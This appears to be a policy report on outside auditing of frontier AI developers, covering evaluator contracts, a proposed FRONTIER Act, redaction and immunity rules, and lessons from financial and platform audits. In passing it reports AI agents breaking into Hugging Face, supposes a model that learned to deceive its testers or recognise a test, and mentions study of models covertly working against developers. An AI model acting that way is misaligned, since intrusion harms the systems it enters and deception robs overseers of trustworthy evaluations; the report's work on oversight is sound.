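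OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it may matter less than it seems. An existing contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, if a model learned to deceive its testers because of how its developer rewarded it in training, the evaluator's finding would include a description of that training, which would also be a trade secret.

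OpenAI had a less obvious kind of influence over the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers adjusted its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

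The researchers said the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They had reason to worry about this even without any threat from OpenAI, because no law would oblige the next developer that had a serious incident to let them in.

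### The November contracts

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them published their terms, which are better than one would expect from the October report.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate people. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's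 board, which will receive the complete findings.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also let Apollo explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the deal.

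A contract can stop a company from cutting a finding because it is embarrassing, and it can require that directors with power over the company receive the full text. A developer could also agree by contract that its auditor will report to the government. But the parties can agree to change a contract at any time, and an evaluator that hopes for another engagement has a reason to agree. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. A developer can also decline to sign a contract, in which case it has no contractual duties to an evaluator.

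The restriction on internal models is probably the most serious of these limits. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the board committee would read about it, but the published terms provide no way for the finding to reach the public or any government. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A licensed verifier, or IVO, that judged such deception a material weakness would have to report it to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

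Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, call for time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable when an early report would reveal an unfixed vulnerability to attackers. Under a contract, however, the same delay usually applies to everyone outside the company, including officials who could keep the report confidential. Under Section 5, the Under Secretary receives the report when the developer does, while the public waits up to 30 days.

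### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators had set out their own terms before the October talks. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, appeared with more than 100 signatures and had over 200 by October, including that of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. It asks frontier companies to:

- rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control, that no frontier company owns or governs, and whose pay does not depend on their findings;
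- embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff;
- limit non-disclosure agreements, allow "prompt and unfiltered communication" with the board, and confine redactions to a time-limited process with listed grounds;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including retaliatory lawsuits, and fund them in a way that survives an unflattering report;
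- give them access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

The letter's grounds for redaction are intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement also covers "other non-public information", which makes it much looser because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

The letter also calls for such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". One reason is that a company can grant editorial control in a contract but cannot easily guarantee that it will invite a critical evaluator back. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this objection to AEF-1, the forum's standard for the terms of an evaluation, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current findings.

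Bak-Coleman (2026) is also suspicious of the forum. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of its twelve member organisations share staff and wealthy donors with the industry they evaluate. If so, they should not define "meaningfully independent". This seems a better argument for letting a legislature write the definition than for rejecting the letter, since limits on redaction and retaliation would protect any evaluator, whoever funds it.

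Researchers without contracts have asked for similar protection. In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced an open letter encouraging AI companies to offer legal and technical protections for good-faith research on their models. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* found that independent evaluation still lacked legal protection and that many researchers did not report the flaws they discovered.

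### Confidentiality and redactions

A statute can override a confidentiality clause in an auditor's contract. Courts ordinarily refuse to enforce a contract term that would make someone break the law, so once a statute requires an IVO to send its report to the Under Secretary, a confidentiality clause cannot stop it. The FRONTIER Act, as the US House of Representatives published it, does this only by implication, because no clause expressly voids contrary terms. It does, however, let a developer impose confidentiality requirements on an IVO only if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

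An IVO has a weaker defense against a breach-of-confidentiality claim when it refers a lesser violation to the Attorney General, because the law permits that referral but does not require it. The developer might argue that the IVO had promised to keep quiet. The yearly compliance auditor's defense is weaker still. The bill lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor for a wider set of purposes, does not say these must be "narrowly tailored", and gives the auditor no duty to the government that would override them. Illinois's law also permits confidentiality terms and places no such duty on the auditor. The second step of the argument therefore fails, because a legislature can make audits compulsory while leaving the auditor's contractual duty of silence almost unchanged.

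Redactions from the public version of an IVO's report must be "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The public version must describe and justify each redaction. These rules are stricter than the Transluce agreement, but the ground covering risk-prevention mechanisms is too broad. A report on whether safeguards work is a report on those mechanisms, so a developer might use this ground to black out a sentence saying that a safeguard had failed. That redaction should be rejected, because a reader can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it, but someone has to make the developer defend it.

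Under the bill, the Under Secretary decides whether a redaction is too broad. The Attorney General, a participating state attorney general or the Under Secretary can trigger a review if they consider a redaction too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full text in private. Neither the IVO, which knows exactly what the developer removed, nor an ordinary reader has the right to ask for a review.

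The section also doesn't specify what happens when the Under Secretary rules against the developer. The developer could probably be penalized, because publishing a report with improper redactions breaches the duty to publish it correctly redacted. The penalty can be up to $1 million for each day the breach continues, but the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to collect it.

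A column in the Financial Express proposes a different referee, an independent reviewer with security expertise. Companies could still challenge errors, since "correcting facts is not editorial control", but the evaluator's conclusion and any material disagreement would stay on the record. An outside reviewer would be further removed from politics than the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, but would add another organisation with access to the industry's secrets.

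Two gaps in the bill limit what the public learns. The compliance audit has no redaction review, and the duty to publish covers an IVO's regular reports but not its supplemental ones. In the earlier example, where an IVO reports in January and changes its mind on 1 March, the public might not learn of the change until August, after the next regular report.

Section 5 also exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials, as a class, from the Freedom of Information Act. Ordinarily, a journalist can request a document from a federal agency and, if the agency refuses, ask a judge to decide whether the refusal was lawful. With the whole class exempt, a judge would have little left to decide. The argument for the exemption is that developers will hand over more if a request cannot expose it. But the Act already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so much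 of the added protection would cover material that is neither.

The exemption applies only to section 5, so the full copy of a compliance audit would depend on the ordinary exceptions for protection from disclosure. The exemption also does not mention state public-records laws, which would presumably govern any copies held by state attorneys general.

### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity against the victims of a catastrophe, with one exception for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. Roughly, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing that it had no justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly probable. Claimants need "clear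 and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and cannot obtain the IVO's documents until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss. The exception does not apply, as a matter of law, to an IVO that followed the section and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations.

The main argument for immunity is that, without it, the organisations best able to do the work might refuse it or hedge their reports so heavily that they became useless. One catastrophe could produce claims far beyond the assets of a non-profit with a few dozen researchers, and an insurer would have almost no claims history from which to price the risk. The clause gives no immunity to the developer, which built the model and profits from it.

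However, the prospect of paying damages is one of the few things that can make a careless auditor take more care. An IVO that signed off after only skimming the records would be negligent, perhaps grossly so, and would very likely still be immune. It could lose its licence, but that would do little for anyone injured. Capping damages, or limiting liability to gross negligence, would address auditors' fear of financial ruin while excusing less carelessness.

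The treatment of property is harder to defend. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that costs businesses $5 billion and injures nobody. Damage above $1 billion counts as a catastrophe under the bill, yet the businesses could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it had deliberately lied in its report.

The immunity also does not cover the lawsuits that evaluators asked for protection from. It applies to claims for losses from a catastrophe, not to a developer's claim that its IVO leaked a trade secret or defamed it. An IVO could defend a report to the Under Secretary by showing that the law required it, but it could not use that defense for a remark to a journalist or an explanation at a conference. The bill has no clause against retaliation by the developer either.

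The signed certificate and the rule against knowing misstatement strengthen an IVO's position with a client who wants a material finding dropped, because the responsible officer would have to sign something false to comply. The bill has no matching rule that expressly forbids a developer to mislead its IVO. A developer that supplied falsified records would arguably breach its duty to give access, and the drafters could state this in the bill.

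### Whether developers would say less

Auditors learn a lot from what people volunteer. If engineers know that an auditor must report its findings to the government, they may volunteer less, write less down or bring a lawyer to the meeting. OpenAI's lawyers have a new reason to advise such caution, because a frank remark to an auditor could become evidence in a case like the one California brought against the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

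Leicht, who writes on AI policy, describes the problem plausibly. He predicts that if staff from the National Security Agency joined a safety team's Slack channel, the channel "would go quiet", whereas outside evaluators have a rapport with these teams. Engineers might come to see an evaluator with a legal duty to report as rather like the agency. Yet the same essay argues for compulsory access. Leicht thinks that evaluators are more likely to go easy on companies that can choose whether to admit them, and that a mandate would let evaluators be more adversarial. He may be right on both counts, in which case an auditor with a mandate would have fewer friendly conversations but would also depend on them less. He bases his view on his sense of how these companies work rather than on measurements.

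Voluntary evaluators get rather little candour at OpenAI now, although the objection also assumes otherwise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the METR investigation, ostensibly over how they shared information with outsiders, and sees a possible chilling effect.

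A statute can make up for some lost candour by giving the auditor a right to records. Section 5 requires access to whatever is reasonably necessary, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusal. A transcript of a model's behaviour contains the same information however guarded staff become. The loss would be greater for things nobody has recorded, such as an engineer's doubt about a test result or a near miss that the team fixed. Auditors in finance have worked under reporting duties for much longer, and their experience is a better guide to how much such duties reduce candour than anything yet known about AI companies.

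### Whether the law would freeze the methods

Tests of AI models become outdated quickly. OpenAI explains in a post on third-party evaluations that today's models use tools and work through many steps, so their performance depends partly on the "harness", the software around the model. A law written when testers mostly asked models questions and graded the answers might now require the wrong test.

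Instead of listing tests, the FRONTIER Act has each licence applicant propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. But other provisions discourage IVOs from making changes. An IVO can also lose its licence for departing from its approved plan in a way that materially impairs its work, and following official recommendations helps to secure its immunity. An IVO that devises a better test may therefore keep running the old one until it has permission to change. The regulations could let IVOs add tests freely and require approval only for dropping one.

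The same incentives favour defensive paperwork. An IVO already has reason to list every conceivable weakness to protect its licence, and developers may start to write minutes and test plans with the auditor in mind. Requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity would help the official who reads them, but no statutory wording will entirely stop people from writing to avoid blame. The objection is strongest against a duty that merely adds documents, and weaker against the seven-day supplemental report, which an IVO files only when it has changed its mind about something important.

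### What stays open to bargaining

Even the stricter tier of the FRONTIER Act leaves much of the relationship for the developer and the IVO to negotiate.

| Matter | What section 5 fixes | What the parties still negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of IVO | It must hold a licence | Which licensed IVO, and on what fee |
| Access | Everything "reasonably necessary", on request | What counts as necessary, day by day |
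| Security | Protocols must be reasonable and narrowly tailored | Rooms, devices, note-taking |
| Timing | A report at least every six months | The schedule of visits and tests |
| Drafts | The final report goes to both recipients at once | Whether the developer comments first, and for how long |
| Ending the work | The developer must retain some IVO | When and why to replace one with another |

The change in the last row affects the developer's position most. At present, a company that dislikes outside scrutiny can go without it, and METR and Redwood had that possibility in mind when they edited their report. Section 5 would remove that option, but the company could still replace a severe IVO with a gentler one. An IVO would therefore have less reason to fear that harsh findings would end outside scrutiny, but as much reason as before to fear losing its own contract.

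## How reporting duties have worked for auditors of banks, listed companies and online platforms

Auditors of British banks have had to report certain findings to the supervisor since 1994, and auditors of listed American companies since 1996. An EU regulation has placed a similar duty on auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers since 2016. In the best-documented failures, most of the problems arose before or after the reporting stage. Some auditors missed the fraud, or saw signs of it but didn't draw the conclusion that would have required them to report. Some supervisors gave too little weight to what auditors told them.

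### BCCI and the origin of the British duty

On 5 July 1991, regulators closed most of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had a large business in London, after uncovering a fraud. Britain's finance minister later told Parliament that the fraud was "unparalleled both in scale and cunning" (Hansard, 1992). At the time, the Banking Act 1987 allowed a bank's auditor to pass information to the Bank of England, then the banking supervisor, without breaching confidentiality, but did not require the auditor to do so.

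BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, had raised concerns about the bank. In a question to the Prime Minister that July, preserved in the John Major Archive, the questioner alleged that the firm had reported in March 1990 that BCCI was close to bankruptcy. The questioner also said that a further auditors' report in October 1990 had described grave and widespread irregularities.

The Chancellor and the Governor of the Bank of England asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate the problems at BCCI. His report, extracts of which appeared in The Independent, found that the problems had come to light largely through the work of Price Waterhouse and an investigating team. He criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing the truth about BCCI rigorously enough and for relying too heavily on the auditors in the later stages. He wrote that supervision was the Bank's own duty, one "which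 cannot be delegated".

Bingham nevertheless recommended a statutory duty on bank auditors to report to the Bank of England. According to Hansard, the government accepted all his recommendations in October 1992, and a parliamentary committee had already proposed something similar. The Independent reported that accounting bodies supported the duty in principle, so they presumably did not expect it to stop clients from talking to auditors. Price Waterhouse eventually accepted a £150,000 fine over its BCCI work. Its chairman, quoted in Accountancy Age's *BCCI*, maintained that BCCI had deceived the firm and cited Bingham's doubt that other auditors "would have acted very differently".

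The new duty took away the auditor's choice about whether to report. This was sensible, but it addressed only part of the failure, because the Bank of England had heard a good deal about BCCI before it acted.

### How the British rule works now

Section 342 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows an auditor of an authorised financial firm to give a regulator information or an opinion without breaching any of the auditor's duties, provided that the auditor acts in good faith and reasonably believes the matter is relevant to the regulator's functions. This applies whether or not the regulator asked. The section also lets the Treasury specify circumstances in which the auditor must report to a regulator. Section 343 covers auditors of companies that have "close links" with an authorised firm, such as its parent.

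*The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* (2001) list those circumstances. The auditor must tell the Financial Conduct Authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the Bank of England if it reasonably believes that:

- the firm has or may have broken a relevant rule, and the breach may be of "material significance" to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers;
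- the information may be of material significance to whether the firm still meets the conditions for its authorisation;
- the firm may be unable to stay in business.

The auditor must also tell the regulator if it cannot give the firm's accounts a clean opinion, or if its audit report has to mention certain defects, such as inadequate accounting records.

The word "may" in the British regulations sets a low threshold for reporting, so an auditor who suspects that a bank has hidden bad loans does not have to prove it first. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day deadline, by contrast, starts only once a licensed verifier (IVO) has reached a firm conclusion. However, the British regulations set no deadline in days, which is a weakness.

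For banks and investment firms, section 342 also requires the auditor to make its disclosure to the firm's management body at the same time as to the regulator, "unless there are compelling reasons not to do so". An obvious reason would be that the directors seem to be responsible for the fraud. The FRONTIER Act's similar rule for IVOs has no such exception, so an IVO that suspected a developer's leaders of falsifying test records would have to alert them, although it might first refer the matter to the Attorney General.

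Having a legal channel did not guarantee that people used it. In the late 1990s the Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over banking supervision from the Bank of England, and auditors' duty to report applied under both supervisors. The Accountant reported evidence from the ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, that auditors had much more frequent contact with the Bank than with the FSA. A supervisor that rarely speaks to auditors misses the doubts they might raise in conversation and receives only what the law requires them to report.

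### Section 10A, step by step

American law gives a listed company a chance to correct a problem before the regulator learns of it. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act applies when an accounting firm auditing the company comes across signs of an illegal act, such as evidence that the company recorded sales that never took place.

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it would affect the accounts.
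2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management "as soon as practicable" and makes sure that the audit committee of the board knows about it.
3. The auditor then watches what the company does. It must report its conclusions directly to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard opinion.
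4. The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company should notify the SEC by Tuesday or, if it doesn't, the auditor should by Wednesday. The earlier steps have no fixed deadlines, so a company can spend months investigating itself while the auditor decides whether its response is "timely".

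Scheck (2011), then chief accountant of the SEC's enforcement division, identified two weak points in those earlier steps in *Remarks before the 2011 AICPA National Conference*. The company might investigate poorly, for instance by using company lawyers who were too close to the people involved. The auditor might also monitor the company's response badly, perhaps because the audit team handled an allegation without consulting specialists elsewhere in its firm.

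Section 10A also protects the auditor from private lawsuits, including by its client, over anything it states in a report to the SEC, and lets the SEC fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. Investors can still sue the firm for a careless audit, so this protection is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's immunity. It is also better targeted, because the bill would shield a careless IVO from lawsuits by victims but does not expressly protect an honest one from lawsuits by its client.

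### Few reports, and two explanations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 29 reports between the start of the duty in 1996 and May 2003 in its *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). The SEC's later *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* gives an average of about five a year over 29 years.

| Period | Reports | Average per year |
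|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to mid-December 1999 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Mid-December 1999 to mid-May 2003 | 23 | 6.7 |
| First 29 years of the duty | About 145 | 5 |

The SEC's average appears to include notices that companies filed after hearing from their auditors, so auditors themselves may have sent fewer. Even the full average is very small for a market with thousands of listed companies.

The AICPA, the accounting profession's trade body, attributed the low number of reports to deterrence. It told GAO that management or the board usually took timely action once an auditor raised an illegal act, which left the auditor with nothing to report. The AICPA had not studied the question and had an obvious interest in this answer, but the mechanism is plausible, and the SEC describes it too. An auditor who must tell the SEC if a company doesn't fix a problem has more leverage than one who can only disapprove.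 On this view, the duty works mostly by prompting companies to act before a report is required, and the number of reports doesn't measure that effect.

Another explanation is that auditors should have reported more. GAO noted that the SEC had processed about 600 enforcement cases in its most recent fiscal year, and that roughly 23 per cent involved accounting or auditing. That is nearly 140 cases in one year, compared with 29 auditor reports in more than seven years. The SEC must therefore have learned of most accounting misconduct in other ways. This does not prove that auditors withheld reports in all the other cases. They may have missed many of the violations, and others may have been too small to meet the test or may have ended once the auditor complained.

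Scheck described several auditors who had evidence of possible illegal acts. One received confirmations that conflicted with what management had said and did not follow them up properly. Another accepted management's explanations despite a warning from the previous auditor, unsigned contracts offered as evidence and an informant who said that some transactions might be fictitious. Because neither auditor concluded that an illegal act was likely, neither reached the point at which the law would have required a report, and neither needed to decide to hide anything from the SEC.

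The SEC rarely took action against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts. By May 2003 it had brought seven such actions. Auditors had settled six of them, accepting suspensions of one to ten years in five. The journalist Francine McKenna (2012) asked the SEC how many reports it had received in each year from 2007 to September 2011, a period that included the financial crisis. The SEC refused to tell her because it treats the reports as confidential investigative records. It also said it had found no records of actions in those years against auditors for failing to report. In April 2011 it sanctioned Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers under section 10A after a fraud at Satyam, an outsourcing company, but for inadequate procedures to detect illegal acts.

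Deterrence and silence probably both contributed to the low number of reports, as did the high threshold for reporting, which the SEC itself names as a cause. The enforcement cases suggest that auditors stayed silent mostly because they missed illegal acts or misjudged them. Measuring deterrence would require a count of the illegal acts that companies corrected after auditors raised them, and neither GAO nor the SEC gives one. A law on AI auditors could require an annual count of serious problems raised and resolved. The count would reveal no trade secrets and would help officials interpret a year in which no auditor raised an alarm.

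The reports the SEC did receive were useful. The SEC told GAO that it investigated all 29. By May 2003 it had brought actions against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten more. It had closed the other 11 without formal action, sometimes because the company had made corrections that satisfied it.

It is more doubtful whether regulators should have AI auditors report to the company first, as section 10A does. If a company corrects its accounts before publishing them, investors never rely on the false ones, but a developer that releases a model before finishing its tests for biological risks has already given the public access, even if it completes the tests afterwards. If it completed them promptly, the government might never learn of the early release under a rule like section 10A. Telling the company first suits a late document or an incomplete record better than it suits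 a breach that has already exposed people to danger.

### Article 12 and Wirecard

BCCI also led to an EU directive in 1995 that required member states to impose reporting duties on the auditors of financial firms. The 2001 British regulations partly implement that directive. Article 12 of Regulation 537/2014 later imposed similar duties on the auditors of all "public-interest entities", which include listed companies as well as banks and insurers.

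Under Article 12, the auditor must promptly tell the authorities about information that may lead to a material breach of the laws governing the company's business, a material threat to the company's survival, or anything other than a clean audit opinion. An auditor does not breach its contract by reporting in good faith. Article 7 of the same regulation, which resembles section 10A, covers suspected irregularities, including fraud. The auditor first asks the company to investigate, and informs the authorities if the company does not.

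Both articles had applied for four years when Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade but refused to sign those for 2019 because it could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in bank accounts in Asia. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after the refusal. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its earlier audits and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients for two years.

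Article 12 could not help much while EY believed that the money was there, because it covers only information of which the auditor "has become aware". An auditor that checks too little can therefore truthfully say that it has little to report. Lenders and investors reacted at once when EY eventually refused to give an opinion, which suggests that the ordinary power to withhold one can have more effect than a confidential warning.

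It is also unclear how Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, would have responded to an earlier warning. In 2019, after newspapers reported suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard, BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against its shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists. An official who already sees a company as a victim may be less inclined to believe an auditor's doubts about it.

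### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer match for the AI laws in one respect, because its auditors examine conduct and systems instead of accounts. Article 37 requires each online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year "at its own expense" (Google, 2025). The platform must send the full report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publish a version without confidential material. The Illinois law also places the duty to report on the company, but it does not give officials the full report.

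The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, counts adverse or qualified conclusions for 18 of the 19. The auditors reached these conclusions even though the platforms had chosen and paid them. Deloitte and KPMG both sell audits, which may colour their view of the system.

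That many failures can be hard for a regulator to use. With 178 obligations, a service that missed a minor deadline may get much the same overall verdict as one that neglected a serious danger, so the regulator has to read the findings on each obligation to tell them apart. The second round of audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. Content moderation received more negative opinions than any other subject, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

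Critics also question what the auditors measured. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research project that tracks the law, highlights compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. For example, if the law requires a platform to handle complaints in a timely way and the platform defines "timely" as within 30 days, a favourable opinion may mean only that the platform met an easy target. An auditor checking an AI developer's compliance with its own framework faces the same difficulty.

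X's case raises doubts about how the European Commission uses the audit reports. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned obligations that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X hired a different auditor, BDO, rather than work to implement FTI's recommendations, and questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. The Commission's rules for the audits had given auditors a special role in assessing compliance "early on", but on the matters already under investigation FTI could at best give a second opinion.

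### What carries over to AI

Much of the legal drafting would transfer easily to a frontier AI law. The law could protect good-faith disclosures, including unrequested opinions, as section 342 does. It could also borrow the rule that an auditor who resigns must still report. Without that rule, an IVO that found something alarming might prefer to resign without reporting it.

The professional standards behind these duties would not transfer to audits of AI developers. Section 10A requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and it applies to accounting firms that register with a federal board, which also inspects their work. The British regulations refer to company law's requirement that accounts give a "true and fair view". Accountants have detailed rules for deciding when a company may record a sale, but evaluators who disagree about whether a model gives meaningful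 help with a biological weapon have no comparable rulebook, and no established body checks their work.

Even in finance, people disagree about whether auditors can judge how well a company manages its risks. The Accountant reported that a British parliamentary committee accepted advice from the head of the accounting regulator that auditors were not well placed to give additional assurance on financial institutions' risk management. The ICAEW's Michael Izza was more optimistic, arguing that accountants understood the subject well, though they might not yet have the skills to give opinions on it. An IVO's main task would be similar to the one the committee thought unsuitable for auditors, so auditors' success in checking accounts is weak evidence that an IVO could judge safeguards reliably.

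AI auditors also work with different evidence from financial auditors. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a client's balance, and Wirecard collapsed when EY could not get that confirmation. No outsider keeps an equivalent record of what an unreleased model can do. But an AI auditor with enough access can repeat a test on the same model, while an accountant cannot rerun a company's past sales.

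British bank auditors also report to officials who can withdraw a bank's authorisation, so "material significance" to the regulator has a fairly definite meaning. A frontier developer in the United States needs no such authorisation to train or release a model. Section 10A depends on an illegal act, so an equivalent rule for AI would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had broken no law. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO's duty to report does not depend on a breach of the law.

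Finally, there are very few frontier developers. The SEC receives about five reports a year from a market of thousands of companies, which is too few to show whether the duty deters misconduct or auditors are failing to report it. With only a handful of companies under assessment, several years might pass without an emergency report, whether or not the IVOs were diligent. To find out whether they were, the government would have to inspect their working papers and repeat some of their tests.

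## What auditors are allowed to inspect

A frontier developer holds almost all the evidence an auditor needs, including the model itself and the records of how staff tested it. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both entitle auditors to some of this evidence. How much auditors benefit from that right depends on whether someone at the company finds the files, sets up the accounts and answers questions before the report is due.

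### A right of access and access in practice

Take again the developer that promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor checking that promise might want:

- the model, both as released and without its safeguards, because a refusal to answer can hide an ability;
- the model's internal workings, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it, which may show that it recognised a test;
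- training records, which show whether the model had already seen the test questions;
- logs of the tests, with dates and results;
- staff who can explain why a test stopped early;
- the premises, if some records never leave the building;
- computing power to run the tests again;
- time.

A developer can respect a right to all of these and still prevent a thorough test by limiting how many attempts the auditor can make. Suppose the auditor wants to give the model 200 tasks 50 times each, but the developer's system allows only 500 attempts a day. The full test of 10,000 attempts would take 20 days. An auditor with five days could try each task only about 12 times. If the model gives dangerous help on a particular task in one attempt out of 50, the auditor has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 50 tries, but only a 22 per cent chance in 12.

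Auditors can also get fairly good access when no law requires it. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Because METR had no legal right to this access, OpenAI could offer less for its next model.

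### Levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the word more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by separating access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators can query the model and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words. With white-box access, evaluators can see all the model's internal numbers and train it further. The information evaluators receive can range from almost nothing to details of the training data, the company's own test results and its safeguards. The time they get ranges from none before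 release to more than 20 working days. The paper defines three levels by combining access, information and time.

| Level | Model access and information | When it might suit | Matching phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
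| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

The last column is the paper's own reading of the Code, and the paper says the standards are likely to change. It argues that deeper access should make auditors less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

The levels give evaluators and companies a common shorthand, but the elements of a level are not always granted together. Two months with only a model's answers could easily be worth more to an evaluator than four days with full access to its internals. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The levels also concern tests of dangerous capabilities. An auditor checking whether a company kept its promises may need many emails and meeting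 minutes but no access to the model's internals.

### An experiment on how much access helps

In November, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured the value of access in three simulated audits. In each one, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. The researchers trained the probe on examples with known answers and varied how much of the audited model's internals it could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which represents the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

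The audited models pass their input through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another, until the last produces an answer. At first the probe had access only to the answer. It then gained access to the raw scores or probabilities behind it, and after that to the layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

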